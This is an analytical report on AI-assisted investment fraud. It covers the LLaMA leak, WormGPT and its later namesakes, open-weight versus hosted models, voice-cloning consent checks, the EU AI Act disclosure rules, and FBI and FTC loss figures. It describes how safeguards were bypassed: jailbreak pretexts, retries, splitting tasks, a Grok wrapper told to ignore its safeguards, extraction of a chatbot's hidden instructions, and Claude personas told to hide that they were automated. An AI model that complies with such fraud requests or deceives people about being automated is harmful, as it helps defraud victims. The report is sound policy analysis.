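### LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion parameters, and let approved researchers download the weights. Within days someone put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and by March anyone could copy it.

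That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. They listed fraud, spam, malware and harassment among the risks, and asked whether Meta was tracking the use of LLaMA to defraud Meta's own users. They conceded that open models help researchers find and fix flaws, and that criminals had already misused ChatGPT for financial fraud.

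The senators compared how the two models responded to a request for a note "pretending to be someone's son asking for money". ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote the note. The safeguards did differ, but ChatGPT's refusal would hardly delay a fraudster, who could write such a note in a few minutes or ask ChatGPT for it without mentioning the pretence.

The senators also pointed out that people were using LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Romance baiters do similar work, but the news story they cited was about people trying to get more matches, and the letter named no fraud victim.

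Six weeks later, Meta published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, and later those of Llama 3.1 and Llama 4. The leak therefore gave the public such a model about four and a half months before Meta released one itself.

LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, was also much weaker than OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, gives Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9 on four tests, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A fraudster who wanted fluent messages in 2023 would probably have done better with ChatGPT. There is far stronger evidence that Meta's advertising system helped investment fraudsters than that LLaMA did.

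### WormGPT

WormGPT, the best-known chatbot sold to criminals, did not depend on the LLaMA leak. Its seller, who called himself "Last", began work in February 2023 and launched it in June on Hack Forums, a site where people trade hacking tools. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) gives the usual price as €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, with a private installation for about €5,000.

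The journalist Brian Krebs traced "Last" to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. Morais told Krebs on Security (2023) that WormGPT had run on GPT-J from the start. EleutherAI, a research group, had published GPT-J in 2021 without training it to refuse requests, so Morais had few restrictions to remove. The model has six billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the largest LLaMA.

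According to Unit 42, a security company's research team, WormGPT's creator also claimed to have fine-tuned the model (trained it further on extra data). Morais said this large collection of data set his product apart. But he told Krebs that it was no different from "any other uncensored AI", or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals.

About 200 customers had paid for WormGPT, by Morais's count. If they all paid the yearly price, he and his partners took in around €110,000. The single division of a Myanmar scam compound that Gressel and colleagues studied had more workers, about 300, than WormGPT had customers.

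SlashNext, a security firm, asked WormGPT for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". Two readers who commented on Krebs's article thought the email was obviously suspicious. Nobody had tested it on potential victims. Writing a single request to pay an invoice is also a different task from carrying on the weeks of conversation that precede many investment frauds.

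By August 2023 Morais said he had blocked requests about financial crime and was trying to block fake invoices too. He could restrict or close WormGPT because its customers used GPT-J through his service, whereas EleutherAI could not have recalled GPT-J itself. He and his partners closed the service on 8 August, the day Krebs named him, and blamed the media attention, but anyone with the skill to run GPT-J could still do so.

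### Later products with the same name

Other sellers soon offered FraudGPT, EvilGPT, DarkGPT and similar products. Sophos, another security company, looked through four criminal forums and found a lot of scepticism, including allegations that some of these chatbots were themselves scams, which criminal buyers could not easily report to the police.

Two unrelated sellers later used the WormGPT name on another criminal forum, one in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Simonovich gained access to both chatbots and concluded that neither seller had built a model. The 2024 product ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The 2025 product passed customers' requests to Grok, a model hosted by Elon Musk's xAI, with added instructions to ignore its safeguards.

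Simonovich worked this out mainly from the chatbots' answers and from hidden instructions he got them to reveal. Models sometimes misidentify themselves, so this is weaker evidence than an account record. The case for Mixtral is fairly good because the hidden instructions mention Mixtral and the chatbot gave technical details that match its design.

xAI could have closed the Grok seller's account, while Mistral had no such power over copies of Mixtral. But both sellers reached their customers through Telegram, which could have removed either product whatever model it used. The Mixtral seller's Telegram channel had about 7,500 members, but joining a channel is free and many of them may never have paid.

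### Looking for open models in fraud cases

A brief search turned up no indictment, complaint or police report that names a leaked or open-weight model in an investment fraud, though one may exist. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* that incident reports rarely specify which model criminals used.

Even detailed investigations can leave this open. C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026) examines two sets of software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines used. One, KT Smart Translation, combined four translation services powered by language models and covered more than 100 languages. The other let scammers manage conversations on 15 platforms, send automated replies and pass victims to colleagues.

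The Associated Press (2026), in a joint investigation with the television programme *Frontline*, described a man whose targets ranged from a widowed tailor in Kurdistan to a port officer in Argentina. His software used models from American technology companies. Those companies release some models for download and host others, so it is unclear from the models' origin alone whether anyone could have cut off his access.

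In one crypto case, researchers did identify the model, Google's hosted Gemini. Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker's Fraud Campaign* (2026) describes a man who got around Gemini's safeguards and used it to plan a pump-and-dump scheme aimed at followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory on Telegram. He asked Gemini how much he could make once his Telegram bot had 5,000 active users, and how professional call centres defraud North Americans.

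Investigators are more likely to learn that a fraudster used a hosted model than a local one, because the hosted model's developer has account records and some reason to check them. *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (Reuters, 2025) reports that OpenAI said its investigators watch for abuse, after a man freed from a compound described using ChatGPT there. Nobody keeps such records for a model on a fraudster's own computer, so police would probably have to seize the computer to find the model.

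The lack of known cases is weak evidence that frauds using private models are rare, because police may rarely identify the model publicly. If they did so in 2% of these frauds, the chance of no public report would be about 36% after 50 frauds (0.98^50) and less than 2% after 200. If they did so in only 0.2%, the chance of no report after 200 frauds would still be about 67%.

Interviews with insiders are more informative because they don't depend on a developer's records. Insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues described daily use of ChatGPT and a ban on Chinese models for fear of surveillance. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A syndicate could run one on its own computers without sending anything to China, but the bosses may not have known or trusted that. Some workers may also not have known which models their software used. Even so, the interviews suggest that compounds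 relied mainly on hosted models until at least 2025.

### What an open model adds

The case against openness is that developers cannot recall or monitor downloaded copies of a model, or stop people from altering them. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that developers cannot make people install fixes, and that takedowns by websites such as Hugging Face hinder casual users more than determined ones.

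Developers can make open models safer by removing dangerous material before training. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later. The method may work for subjects such as biological weapons, where the model needs specialised knowledge. A romance baiter mostly needs a model that can hold a friendly conversation and translate well, and no developer would want to remove those abilities.

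*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that this loss of control doesn't show how much harm openness causes. It proposes measuring the marginal risk of openness, which is the risk it adds compared with hosted models and older technology such as web search. Researchers would describe the threat, establish how much of it already exists and which defences work, and then look for evidence that open models make it worse. They would also consider how easily people could defend against any increase, and state the uncertainties.

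Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. One was Julian Hazell's 2023 study of targeted email scams, which lacked an account of existing defences and evidence of marginal risk. According to Mai and colleagues, Hazell used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate messages to more than 600 British members of parliament. Both are hosted models, so the study is better evidence that AI can write scam emails than that open models make such scams more common.

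Investment fraud was already a large business before language models, and many of the defences against it work whichever model a fraudster uses. A bank can question a transfer to a crypto exchange without knowing who wrote the messages that led to it. Open models also have benefits that a marginal-risk estimate leaves out. For example, a bank could run one on its own computers to search customers' records for signs of fraud, without sending the data to an AI company.

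Mai and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test that comes closer to measuring the difference. They put fixed series of questions about romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation to 14 models, including two open-weight models retrained to remove their refusals. Another model graded each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 6 (a tool that could carry out the task almost by itself).

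Across all the models, 5.6% of answers scored 4 or more, meaning they contained material a criminal could use immediately. For the two uncensored models, the figure was 22.5%. One of these was a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, small enough to run on many home computers. When asked for invented backstories for dating profiles, it supplied them but added that "the key to creating a believable profile is to be authentic and honest".

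Removing the refusals did not make the models more knowledgeable. When the researchers disguised the purpose of their questions, the uncensored Llama averaged 2.85 on a separate scale for useful information, while Mistral Medium averaged 3.11 with its safeguards in place. The researchers also relied on experts' judgment of what a web search would find rather than having people search, so even this test lacks one of the comparisons that the marginal-risk argument requires. Scam compounds already have scripts and training manuals, so they probably do not lack advice on how to run a romance scam.

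The marginal-risk test has weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues point out that many small increases can add up. If each of ten releases raised fraud by 2%, each might look acceptable, but together they would raise it by about 22%. The result also depends on how well hosted models resist misuse. An open model adds little risk while fraudsters can easily get the same help from ChatGPT, but it would add more if OpenAI and its competitors made their models better at refusing to help with fraud.

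### The gap in late 2026

Fraudsters who choose an open model no longer have to accept a much worse one, as they did in 2023. Researchers measure the gap between open and hosted models by how long ago the best hosted model reached the best open model's current score.

| Date (2026) | Ability tested | How far open models trailed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
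| July | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| December | General | 93 days (best Chinese model) | Raschka |
| December | General | 177 days (best American model) | Raschka |

The figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). All three compare models that the public can use, and companies may have better ones they have not released.

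For fraud, whether open models are good enough matters more than whether they are the best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, was already good enough to win volunteers' trust in Gressel and colleagues' seven-day trial. Amazon's Ergo, the American model in the table, matches the general ability hosted models reached in June 2026. General tests don't measure charm, but an open model that is more than a year ahead of Claude 3.7 on those tests can probably hold a friendly conversation about as well as Claude 3.7 can.

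The largest open models need expensive servers, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card caught up with the best available models within a year. If that still holds, a fraudster with a good gaming computer can now run a model comparable to the leading ones of late 2025.

Some open models may not need altering. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave the Chinese model GLM-5.2 a set of hazardous tasks in cybersecurity and biology, and the model refused none of them. The tasks did not cover fraud, but a model that complies with them is unlikely to refuse to write messages for a romance scam.

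According to The Decoder, AISI recognises the benefits of open weights but calls them "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Fraudsters can keep the models they already have, which are good enough for much of their work, and this weakens the case for restricting future models to prevent fraud. There may be good reasons to withhold a model that could help someone make a weapon, but doing so would not stop scam compounds from using existing chatbots.

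### Text, voices and faces

Fraudsters have good alternatives to open models for writing text. Hosted models readily write friendly messages, and so can people. The main advantage of an open model is that no provider can close the fraudster's account. This matters little to a worker who can open another account in minutes, but a ban could stop thousands of automated conversations at once. Open text models may therefore become more important to fraudsters if scam compounds automate.

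Fraudsters can't easily replace a voice-cloning model with low-paid workers, because few people can imitate a particular celebrity. In one study cited by Bengio and colleagues, listeners mistook AI copies of a voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. A hosted service can ask for proof that the speaker has agreed to the copy, but someone running an open model can skip that step. How much open models help fraudsters therefore depends on how strictly hosted services check for consent.

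Investment fraudsters need cloned voices less than criminals who phone people and pretend to be their relatives. An advertiser can use a cloned voice for a fake endorsement, but the call centre agents who take most of the money can speak in their own voices. Annika Gustafson had never met "Anthony" in Tbilisi, so he only had to sound like a financial adviser.

Software that runs on the fraudster's own computer probably matters most for faking faces, because a ring without it would need women to take its video calls. Kapoor and colleagues observe that software for altering pictures of people runs on ordinary computers and has already spread widely. They were writing about fake intimate images, for which they judged the marginal risk of open models considerable. They thought it infeasible to stop people from getting general image models, but feasible to crack down on versions made specifically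 for abuse.

The face-swapping software Haotian AI is one such specialised product. Its makers sell it instead of publishing it, so a ban on open-weight models would not directly stop them. Police and Telegram can still act against the sellers and their sales channels, much as WormGPT closed because of publicity, but copies already installed in the compounds would be harder to reach.

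## Safeguards on commercial chatbots and voice tools

Scam compounds seem to rely mainly on hosted models, so they depend on companies that can refuse their requests or close their accounts. In 2025 Reuters tested how well refusals worked in six leading chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

### Phishing emails for older people

Reporters asked the chatbots for phishing emails aimed at older Americans. Such emails try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away personal details. According to the Reuters article, which Carrier Management republished, Grok wrote an appeal for an invented charity even though the reporter had openly asked for a phishing email. The other five mostly refused when the purpose was plain, but complied when reporters claimed to be studying phishing or writing a novel. ChatGPT, which had just moved to the GPT-5 model, at first called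 one request a scam, but wrote three emails after the tester added, "Please help."

The same request could also get different answers in different sessions. Grok refused to write an email asking older people for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later in a new chat. If a chatbot refuses a request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting it to comply at least once (1 − 0.9^10). A high refusal rate therefore gives little protection against a persistent fraudster unless the company notices the repeated attempts.

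Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies phishing, then helped Reuters test nine of the emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Five of the chatbots had written these emails, and the test left out Gemini. About 11% of the volunteers (roughly 12) clicked on a link, though with a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 6% to 18%. Emails by Meta AI, Grok and Claude drew clicks and those by ChatGPT and DeepSeek did not, but Heiding had not designed the test to compare chatbots.

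Reuters noted for comparison that 5.8% of the test emails companies sent to their own employees in 2024 had fooled the recipient. Heiding's figure isn't directly comparable because it is a percentage of people, each of whom received several emails. If everyone received three and nobody clicked more than once, fewer than 4% of his emails succeeded. The reporters had also chosen the nine most convincing emails from several dozen, and the volunteers received none written by people, so the test can't show whether AI made the emails more effective.

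The study measured phishing, not investment losses. The evidence about refusals is more useful, but even if chatbots refused every phishing request, romance baiters could still ask them for translations and friendly replies.

After Reuters contacted Google, the company said it had retrained Gemini. The 2026 test by Mai and colleagues gives some idea of how newer safeguards perform. About 2.8% of answers from models other than the two uncensored ones contained material that a criminal could use immediately. This figure assumes that every model answered the same number of questions.

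Fraudsters can still avoid many refusals by splitting a job into small, harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to build malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split up the work this way.

### Consent checks for cloned voices

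Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, reviewed six voice-cloning services in March 2025. Its report *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of them did not take basic steps to stop people from cloning a voice without permission. Those four, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only asked users to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to use the voice.

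Resemble AI required a live recording, but the reviewers got around this by playing an old recording from a computer, according to NBC Miami. Descript made the speaker read out a consent statement. NBC Miami calls this somewhat effective, because a fraudster would first have to clone the voice on another service and make the clone read the statement. IT Brew (2025) reports that the check was easy to bypass. It probably was, because a fraudster could make the clone with one of the four competitors that asked only for a declaration.

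Claburn reported that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript also let people open an account with only a name and email address. If a cloned voice appeared in a fraudulent advertisement, the company might be able to trace it to an account but not to a person.

Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the review covered a small sample, relied partly on companies' own reports and did not get replies from all of them. The companies may have tightened their checks since March 2025. At the time, though, an affiliate who wanted Elon Musk's voice for an advertisement had little need to install an open model.

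### Scam operations that the AI companies found

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on some of the accounts they ban. These reports can show how fraudsters wrote their messages, which the SEC usually can't learn from a victim's phone.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes investment groups on WhatsApp much like those in the Cryptoaiml case. The operators, probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write text messages inviting Americans to join, and one of these messages reached an OpenAI investigator. They invented an entire conversation for the group and translated it from Chinese in a single block. In it, about half a dozen accounts discussed investments, one as the expert and the rest as investors with different levels of confidence.

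OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that a romance-baiting network originating in Cambodia used ChatGPT to translate and write comments on social media. The network often approached American men in their 40s who were doctors or other medical workers by replying to their posts about golf.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a later, partly automated operation that it calls "Date Bait". The operation advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men, and a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them on to Telegram. There, workers using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". The operators calculated a "kill" value for each man, an estimate of how much they could take in the final payment. Their messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars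 a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

The same report covers "False Witness", a recovery scam that used at least six fake law firms and impersonated the FBI's internet crime centre. The operators promised to charge nothing until they had recovered the victim's money, then asked for fees in advance. They used ChatGPT mainly for translation, but also to make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association.

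OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another network, which probably operated in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city known for scam compounds. The network's members used dating profiles to lead people into fake investments in crypto and gold. They also made images of forged passports and share purchase confirmations. Some used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned escape attempts.

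The largest romance case Anthropic has published involves a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps for Americans. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but about three quarters of the profiles were AI personas running on Claude. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person. Hired workers handled the video calls. The studio made its money by charging for messages, so this was not investment fraud. Still, a hosted model held romantic conversations on a scale that no insider described to Gressel and colleagues.

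### How the companies found them, and what the bans achieved

Some of these investigations began with tips from outsiders. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead on the Poipet network. According to Anthropic (2025), an independent researcher alerted the company to a Telegram bot that offered AI tools for romance scams and had more than 10,000 monthly users. The seller advertised Claude as the bot's "high EQ model", meaning one with high emotional intelligence. The companies say less about how they found the other operations, perhaps because fraudsters could use the details to avoid detection.

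A ban interrupts a scam operation and lets the company warn others. OpenAI and Anthropic told other technology companies about the operations they found. But OpenAI says large scam centres very often try to start again. When WhatsApp banned the fake investment groups, the operators wrote to members claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them.

Fraudsters can also switch models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people OpenAI bans increasingly seem to use several AI models. The dating studio used one company's model for its personas and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. Anthropic told some of those companies what it had found.

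Two cases unrelated to fraud suggest that the timing of a ban matters. Anthropic banned a reseller that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude, but the operator returned within days. When automated checks banned two of four accounts that a North Korean hacking group had just opened, the group abandoned the other two without sending any requests. The hackers had invested almost nothing by then, whereas the reseller already had customers and software to protect.

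OpenAI's accounts of Date Bait and the Poipet network mention no arrests or recovered money. Anthropic says its published cases are not typical misuse, so they can't show how much fraud goes unnoticed.

### Using ChatGPT to spot scams

In an October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers use it to run them, and said that people seek this help millions of times a month. For every scam operation in the report, OpenAI had seen ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for someone who asked.

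Together, the two statements imply that fraudsters use ChatGPT at least about 670,000 times a month. This assumes that people use it to check for scams at least two million times a month, and that these checks are at most three times as common as fraudulent uses.

Each use also counts equally in the ratio, however much harm it does or prevents. A fraudster might use ChatGPT once to translate a text message, then send it to 10,000 phones. If 30 recipients ask ChatGPT about it, protective uses outnumber fraudulent ones by 30 to one, although 9,970 people never asked. Many of the 30 may already have been suspicious and unlikely to pay.

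OpenAI can count only the fraudulent uses it recognises, and a scammer's request to translate a friendly message is much harder to identify than a request to check a possible scam, where the user states the purpose. The true ratio of scam checks to fraudulent uses could therefore be well below three to one. The estimate is evidence that many people find ChatGPT useful for checking suspicious messages, but it does not show that the product prevents more fraud than it assists.

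### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Fraud it could catch | Cost to honest users | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Open requests for scam emails or forged documents | Novelists and fraud trainers may get no help | An excuse, or a request that looks innocent |
| Account monitoring | One operator running many false identities | Less privacy | Work spread over many accounts |
| Detection across a long conversation | Romance that gradually turns to investment | The company must keep and scan intimate chats | Much of the conversation may happen elsewhere |
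| Identity checks | Banned fraudsters who return | Less anonymity, and no access for some people without documents | Stolen identities and resellers |
| Watermarking | AI-made videos in advertisements | Honest AI-assisted work may attract suspicion | Content without a mark |
| Compulsory disclosure | Chatbots posing as people | Interruptions in games and role-play | Fraudsters who ignore the law |

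Software can block a user's request, the model can refuse to comply, and more software can block the answer. Stricter checks at any stage also block more legitimate requests, and former OpenAI employees told Reuters that companies worry about losing users to more permissive competitors.

AI companies monitor accounts for patterns across many requests. The dating studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic says no single exchange revealed the deception. But the studio told its personas never to admit they were automated and to avoid requests for video calls, and thousands of personas following those instructions look much more suspicious than one. The studio made this pattern harder to see by using resellers and throwaway accounts, so Anthropic had to connect the accounts as well as read the messages. Some business customers have agreements under which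 the AI company keeps none of their data, so it has little to examine later.

Gressel and colleagues propose software that follows a whole conversation, but it can work only if the company sees enough of that conversation. A chatbot company may see only the messages that a worker pastes in, perhaps each in a new chat. It sees much more when a fraudster automates the whole conversation, as the dating studio did. Fraudsters who replace workers with a hosted model therefore give the model's developer a better chance of catching them, even if the payments happen elsewhere.

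Identity checks make it more expensive to replace a banned account. Suppose a false identity costs $50. If each account lasts a month, the fraudster spends $50 a month, but if the company finds each one within a day, the cost rises to about $1,500 a month. The checks work much better when the company also detects misuse quickly. However, Anthropic says resellers already create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards or buy access with stolen credentials. The bosses of a scam compound could also make captive workers register under their real names.

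Watermarking adds a mark that software can read, either in the file's data or as a pattern in the picture, sound or wording. A social media company could check advertisements for AI-generated videos of celebrities this way before accepting them. The mark only identifies the content as AI-made, so the company would still have to decide whether the advertisement was honest. Copying can remove marks from a file's data, and translation can destroy a pattern in the wording. The fake newspaper article that drew in Annika Gustafson might have had no mark, since making it didn't require AI.

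Disclosing the use of AI could help people who are talking to an automated persona. It would help less against a scam-compound worker who uses ChatGPT to translate, because the victim is talking to a person. The worker is lying about who they are and what happens to the money, and a notice about AI would not correct either lie.

### Disclosure duties in force in December 2026

The broadest of these rules are in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and took effect on 2 August 2026, with one exception. According to the law firm Steptoe, an amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave generative AI systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. Reed Smith, another law firm, confirms that the other duties in Article 50 were not delayed.

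The Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own names, from deployers, which use them for more than personal purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out four duties:

- Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI, unless it is obvious.
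- Providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated or manipulated images, video, audio and text, with exceptions such as standard editing.
- Deployers must tell people when they use AI to recognise their emotions or sort them by biometric features.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

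The marking duty could affect voice-cloning companies that sell in the EU, including those based elsewhere. It requires them to mark the audio but not to obtain proof that the speaker agreed to the copy. A fraudster could therefore still clone a celebrity's voice on a service that complies with Article 50, although the mark might make the clone easier for a platform to detect.

The duty to label deepfakes also applies to advertisers outside the EU. The non-binding guidelines give the example of a foreign company that uses a celebrity deepfake in an advertisement shown in the EU. An affiliate advertising Quantum AI with a deepfake of Musk would have to label the video, but someone already committing fraud is unlikely to do so. A missing label might be easier to prove than fraud because investigators would not have to trace any money, but they would still have to find the advertiser.

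Article 50 does not make platforms that only host the advertisement responsible for the missing label, because they are not deployers. The EU's case against Meta rests on the Digital Services Act instead. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, national authorities enforce most of the rules in Article 50, and the EU's AI Office handles the systems it supervises.

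The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI would probably have applied to the dating studio if it had offered its apps in Europe. It probably does not cover a worker who copies ChatGPT's replies into WhatsApp, since the victim never interacts directly with ChatGPT. AI that the law authorises for detecting crime is exempt, which could allow police to run a chatbot that poses as a victim. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that this exemption does not cover chatbots the public can use to report fraud.

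In the United States, legislators introduced bills in 2025 to expand Utah's existing disclosure law, according to Think Global Health. Texas has made it a crime to run financial scams with AI-generated media or phishing messages. But Reuters reported in September 2025 that such laws generally target the fraudsters, and companies whose AI produces the material are not liable.

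## What enforcement records show about regulators' reach

### Reported losses

People reported losing $8.65 billion to investment fraud in 2025, more than to any other crime in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received just over a million complaints from the public about online crime that year, with total losses of $20.9 billion.

| Year | Investment complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
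|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39,570 | $4.57 billion | $115,500 |
| 2024 | 47,919 | $6.57 billion | $137,100 |
| 2025 | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |

Losses rose by 32% in 2025 because the number of complaints rose by 52%, even though the average loss fell by about 14%. Investment fraud probably grew, but victims may also have become more willing to report it.

Crypto investment fraud accounted for $7.2 billion of the losses. The FBI attributes most of it to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked workers. People aged 60 or over filed at least 23% of the investment complaints but reported 41% of the losses, about $208,000 each. The FBI also counted roughly 1,600 complaints, with losses of $160 million, about investment clubs of the kind Cryptoaiml's operators allegedly ran.

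The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, keeps a separate count of fraud losses. According to its report *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), consumers reported losing $7.9 billion to investment scams in 2025, about half of all the fraud losses in its database. This total can't be added to the FBI's because the FTC's database includes complaints that people made to the FBI. The FTC's average loss is just over $10,000, less than a tenth of the FBI's. The FTC figure is probably a median, meaning that half of the victims lost less, while a few very large losses can raise the FBI's average.

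### How a complaint comes to be labelled AI

The FBI's 2025 report is its first to count complaints related to AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for 4,356 of these complaints and $632 million of the losses, or 6% of all investment fraud complaints and 7% of all investment fraud losses.

The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. A complaint about Nathan Fuller's "AI-based bots" would get the label even if he never had a bot, while one from someone who lost their savings to a scam-compound worker using ChatGPT would be left out unless the victim suspected AI was used and said so. Nobody has measured how much the first kind of error inflates the count of AI-assisted fraud or how much the second reduces it, so the $632 million is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

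The FBI treats the $632 million as a minimum. It compares that figure with more than $8 billion in total investment losses and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is likely, given what insiders say about daily use of ChatGPT in the compounds, but the comparison doesn't show it, because frauds that used no AI would produce the same gap.

Investment complaints with the AI label had an average loss of about $145,000, compared with $117,000 for the rest. This is weak evidence that AI makes fraud more costly, because people who lost more may write longer complaints, which have more chances to mention AI.

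The FBI's breakdown of AI-related complaints by crime type is also incomplete. The listed types add up to about 13,500 complaints, some 40% short of the total, so there may be more AI-related investment complaints than the 4,356 listed. Romance baiting is especially hard to count from these figures. The FBI assigns each complaint a single crime type, so a victim who met a supposed partner online and then lost money on a fake platform could appear under either romance or investment. Only 626 complaints about romance and similar confidence scams had the AI label, with losses of $19 million.

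### Losses that nobody reports

Most fraud victims never complain to a government agency. Bagdoyan (2026), a director at Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, cites a 2015 Justice Department estimate in *Consumer Protection* that 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. A study that the FTC uses found that about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles consumer complaints.

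Estimates of the true losses are therefore much larger than the reported totals, and they vary widely. The FTC has said that fraud could have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times what people reported to it. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America estimated the 2025 cost of online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion for fraud that used AI.

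Both of the federation's figures are about seven times the FBI's. The federation seems to have used the same multiplier throughout, which assumes that victims of AI-related fraud report as often as other victims. The $6.3 billion also relies on the FBI's label, so it includes some frauds in which AI was only a sales claim.

Multiplying losses this way also assumes that victims who don't report lose as much as those who do. Suppose 15 of 100 victims report losses of $100,000 each, and the other 85 lost $10,000 each. The reported losses are $1.5 million and the true total is $2.35 million, or 1.6 times as much, but dividing the reported losses by 15% gives $10 million. The method can also underestimate losses. Bagdoyan notes that older people tend to lose more and are less likely to report.

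Congress's auditors have recommended that the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau agree on a definition of a scam and produce one national estimate. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations, and the FBI and the FTC have since pointed out that agencies have different legal powers and duties. Until the agencies agree, the totals can show that investment fraud is a very large problem, but they can't establish its size.

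### Comparing the cases

The agencies' lawsuits cover far fewer victims than the complaints do, but they give dates, names and bank records. The table lists the main American cases of each kind, along with two in which AI was not the selling point. Most of the totals are allegations.

| Case | Role of AI | Began | First US case | Total raised | People named | Outcome and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
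| Mirror Trading | Trading bot | May 2018 | 2022 | $1.73 billion | 1 | Default judgment for about $3.46 billion; 1,281 bitcoin recovered in South Africa |
| PGI Global | Trading platform | 2020 | 2025 | $198 million | 1 | Guilty plea |
| 5 Fruits | Trading bots | 2021 | September 2025 | $4.7 million | 2 | Settled |
| Backward Hat | Trading algorithm | July 2022 | November 2026 | $560 million | 3 | Allegations only; assets frozen |
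| Fuller | Trading bots | October 2022 | May 2026 | $12.3 million | 1 | Allegations only |
| Cryptoaiml | Trading signals | August 2024 | September 2026 | $12.5 million | 0 | Allegations only; most of the money left the country |
| Nate | The company's product | 2020 | April 2025 | $42 million | 1 | Founder pleaded not guilty |
| Spaventa | Some shares in AI companies | December 2020 | 2026 | $74 million | 1 | Allegations only, which he denies |
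| Meyer Global | Some shares in AI companies | By 2024 | September 2026 | $18.5 million | 1 | Allegations only |
| Nambiar | None | November 2018 | April 2026 | $43 million | 1 | Allegations only |
| Goliath Ventures | None | January 2023 | February 2026 | $425 million | 1 | Guilty plea; at least $250 million in restitution agreed |

Backward Hat took investors' money for about 52 months before anyone charged its founders. It did the most damage in the last year, and a freeze at the end of September 2025 would have stopped more than 60% of the money from coming in. Once the agencies acted, they moved quickly. Newsroom America reports that the court in the CFTC's case issued a restraining order, froze the assets and appointed a temporary receiver.

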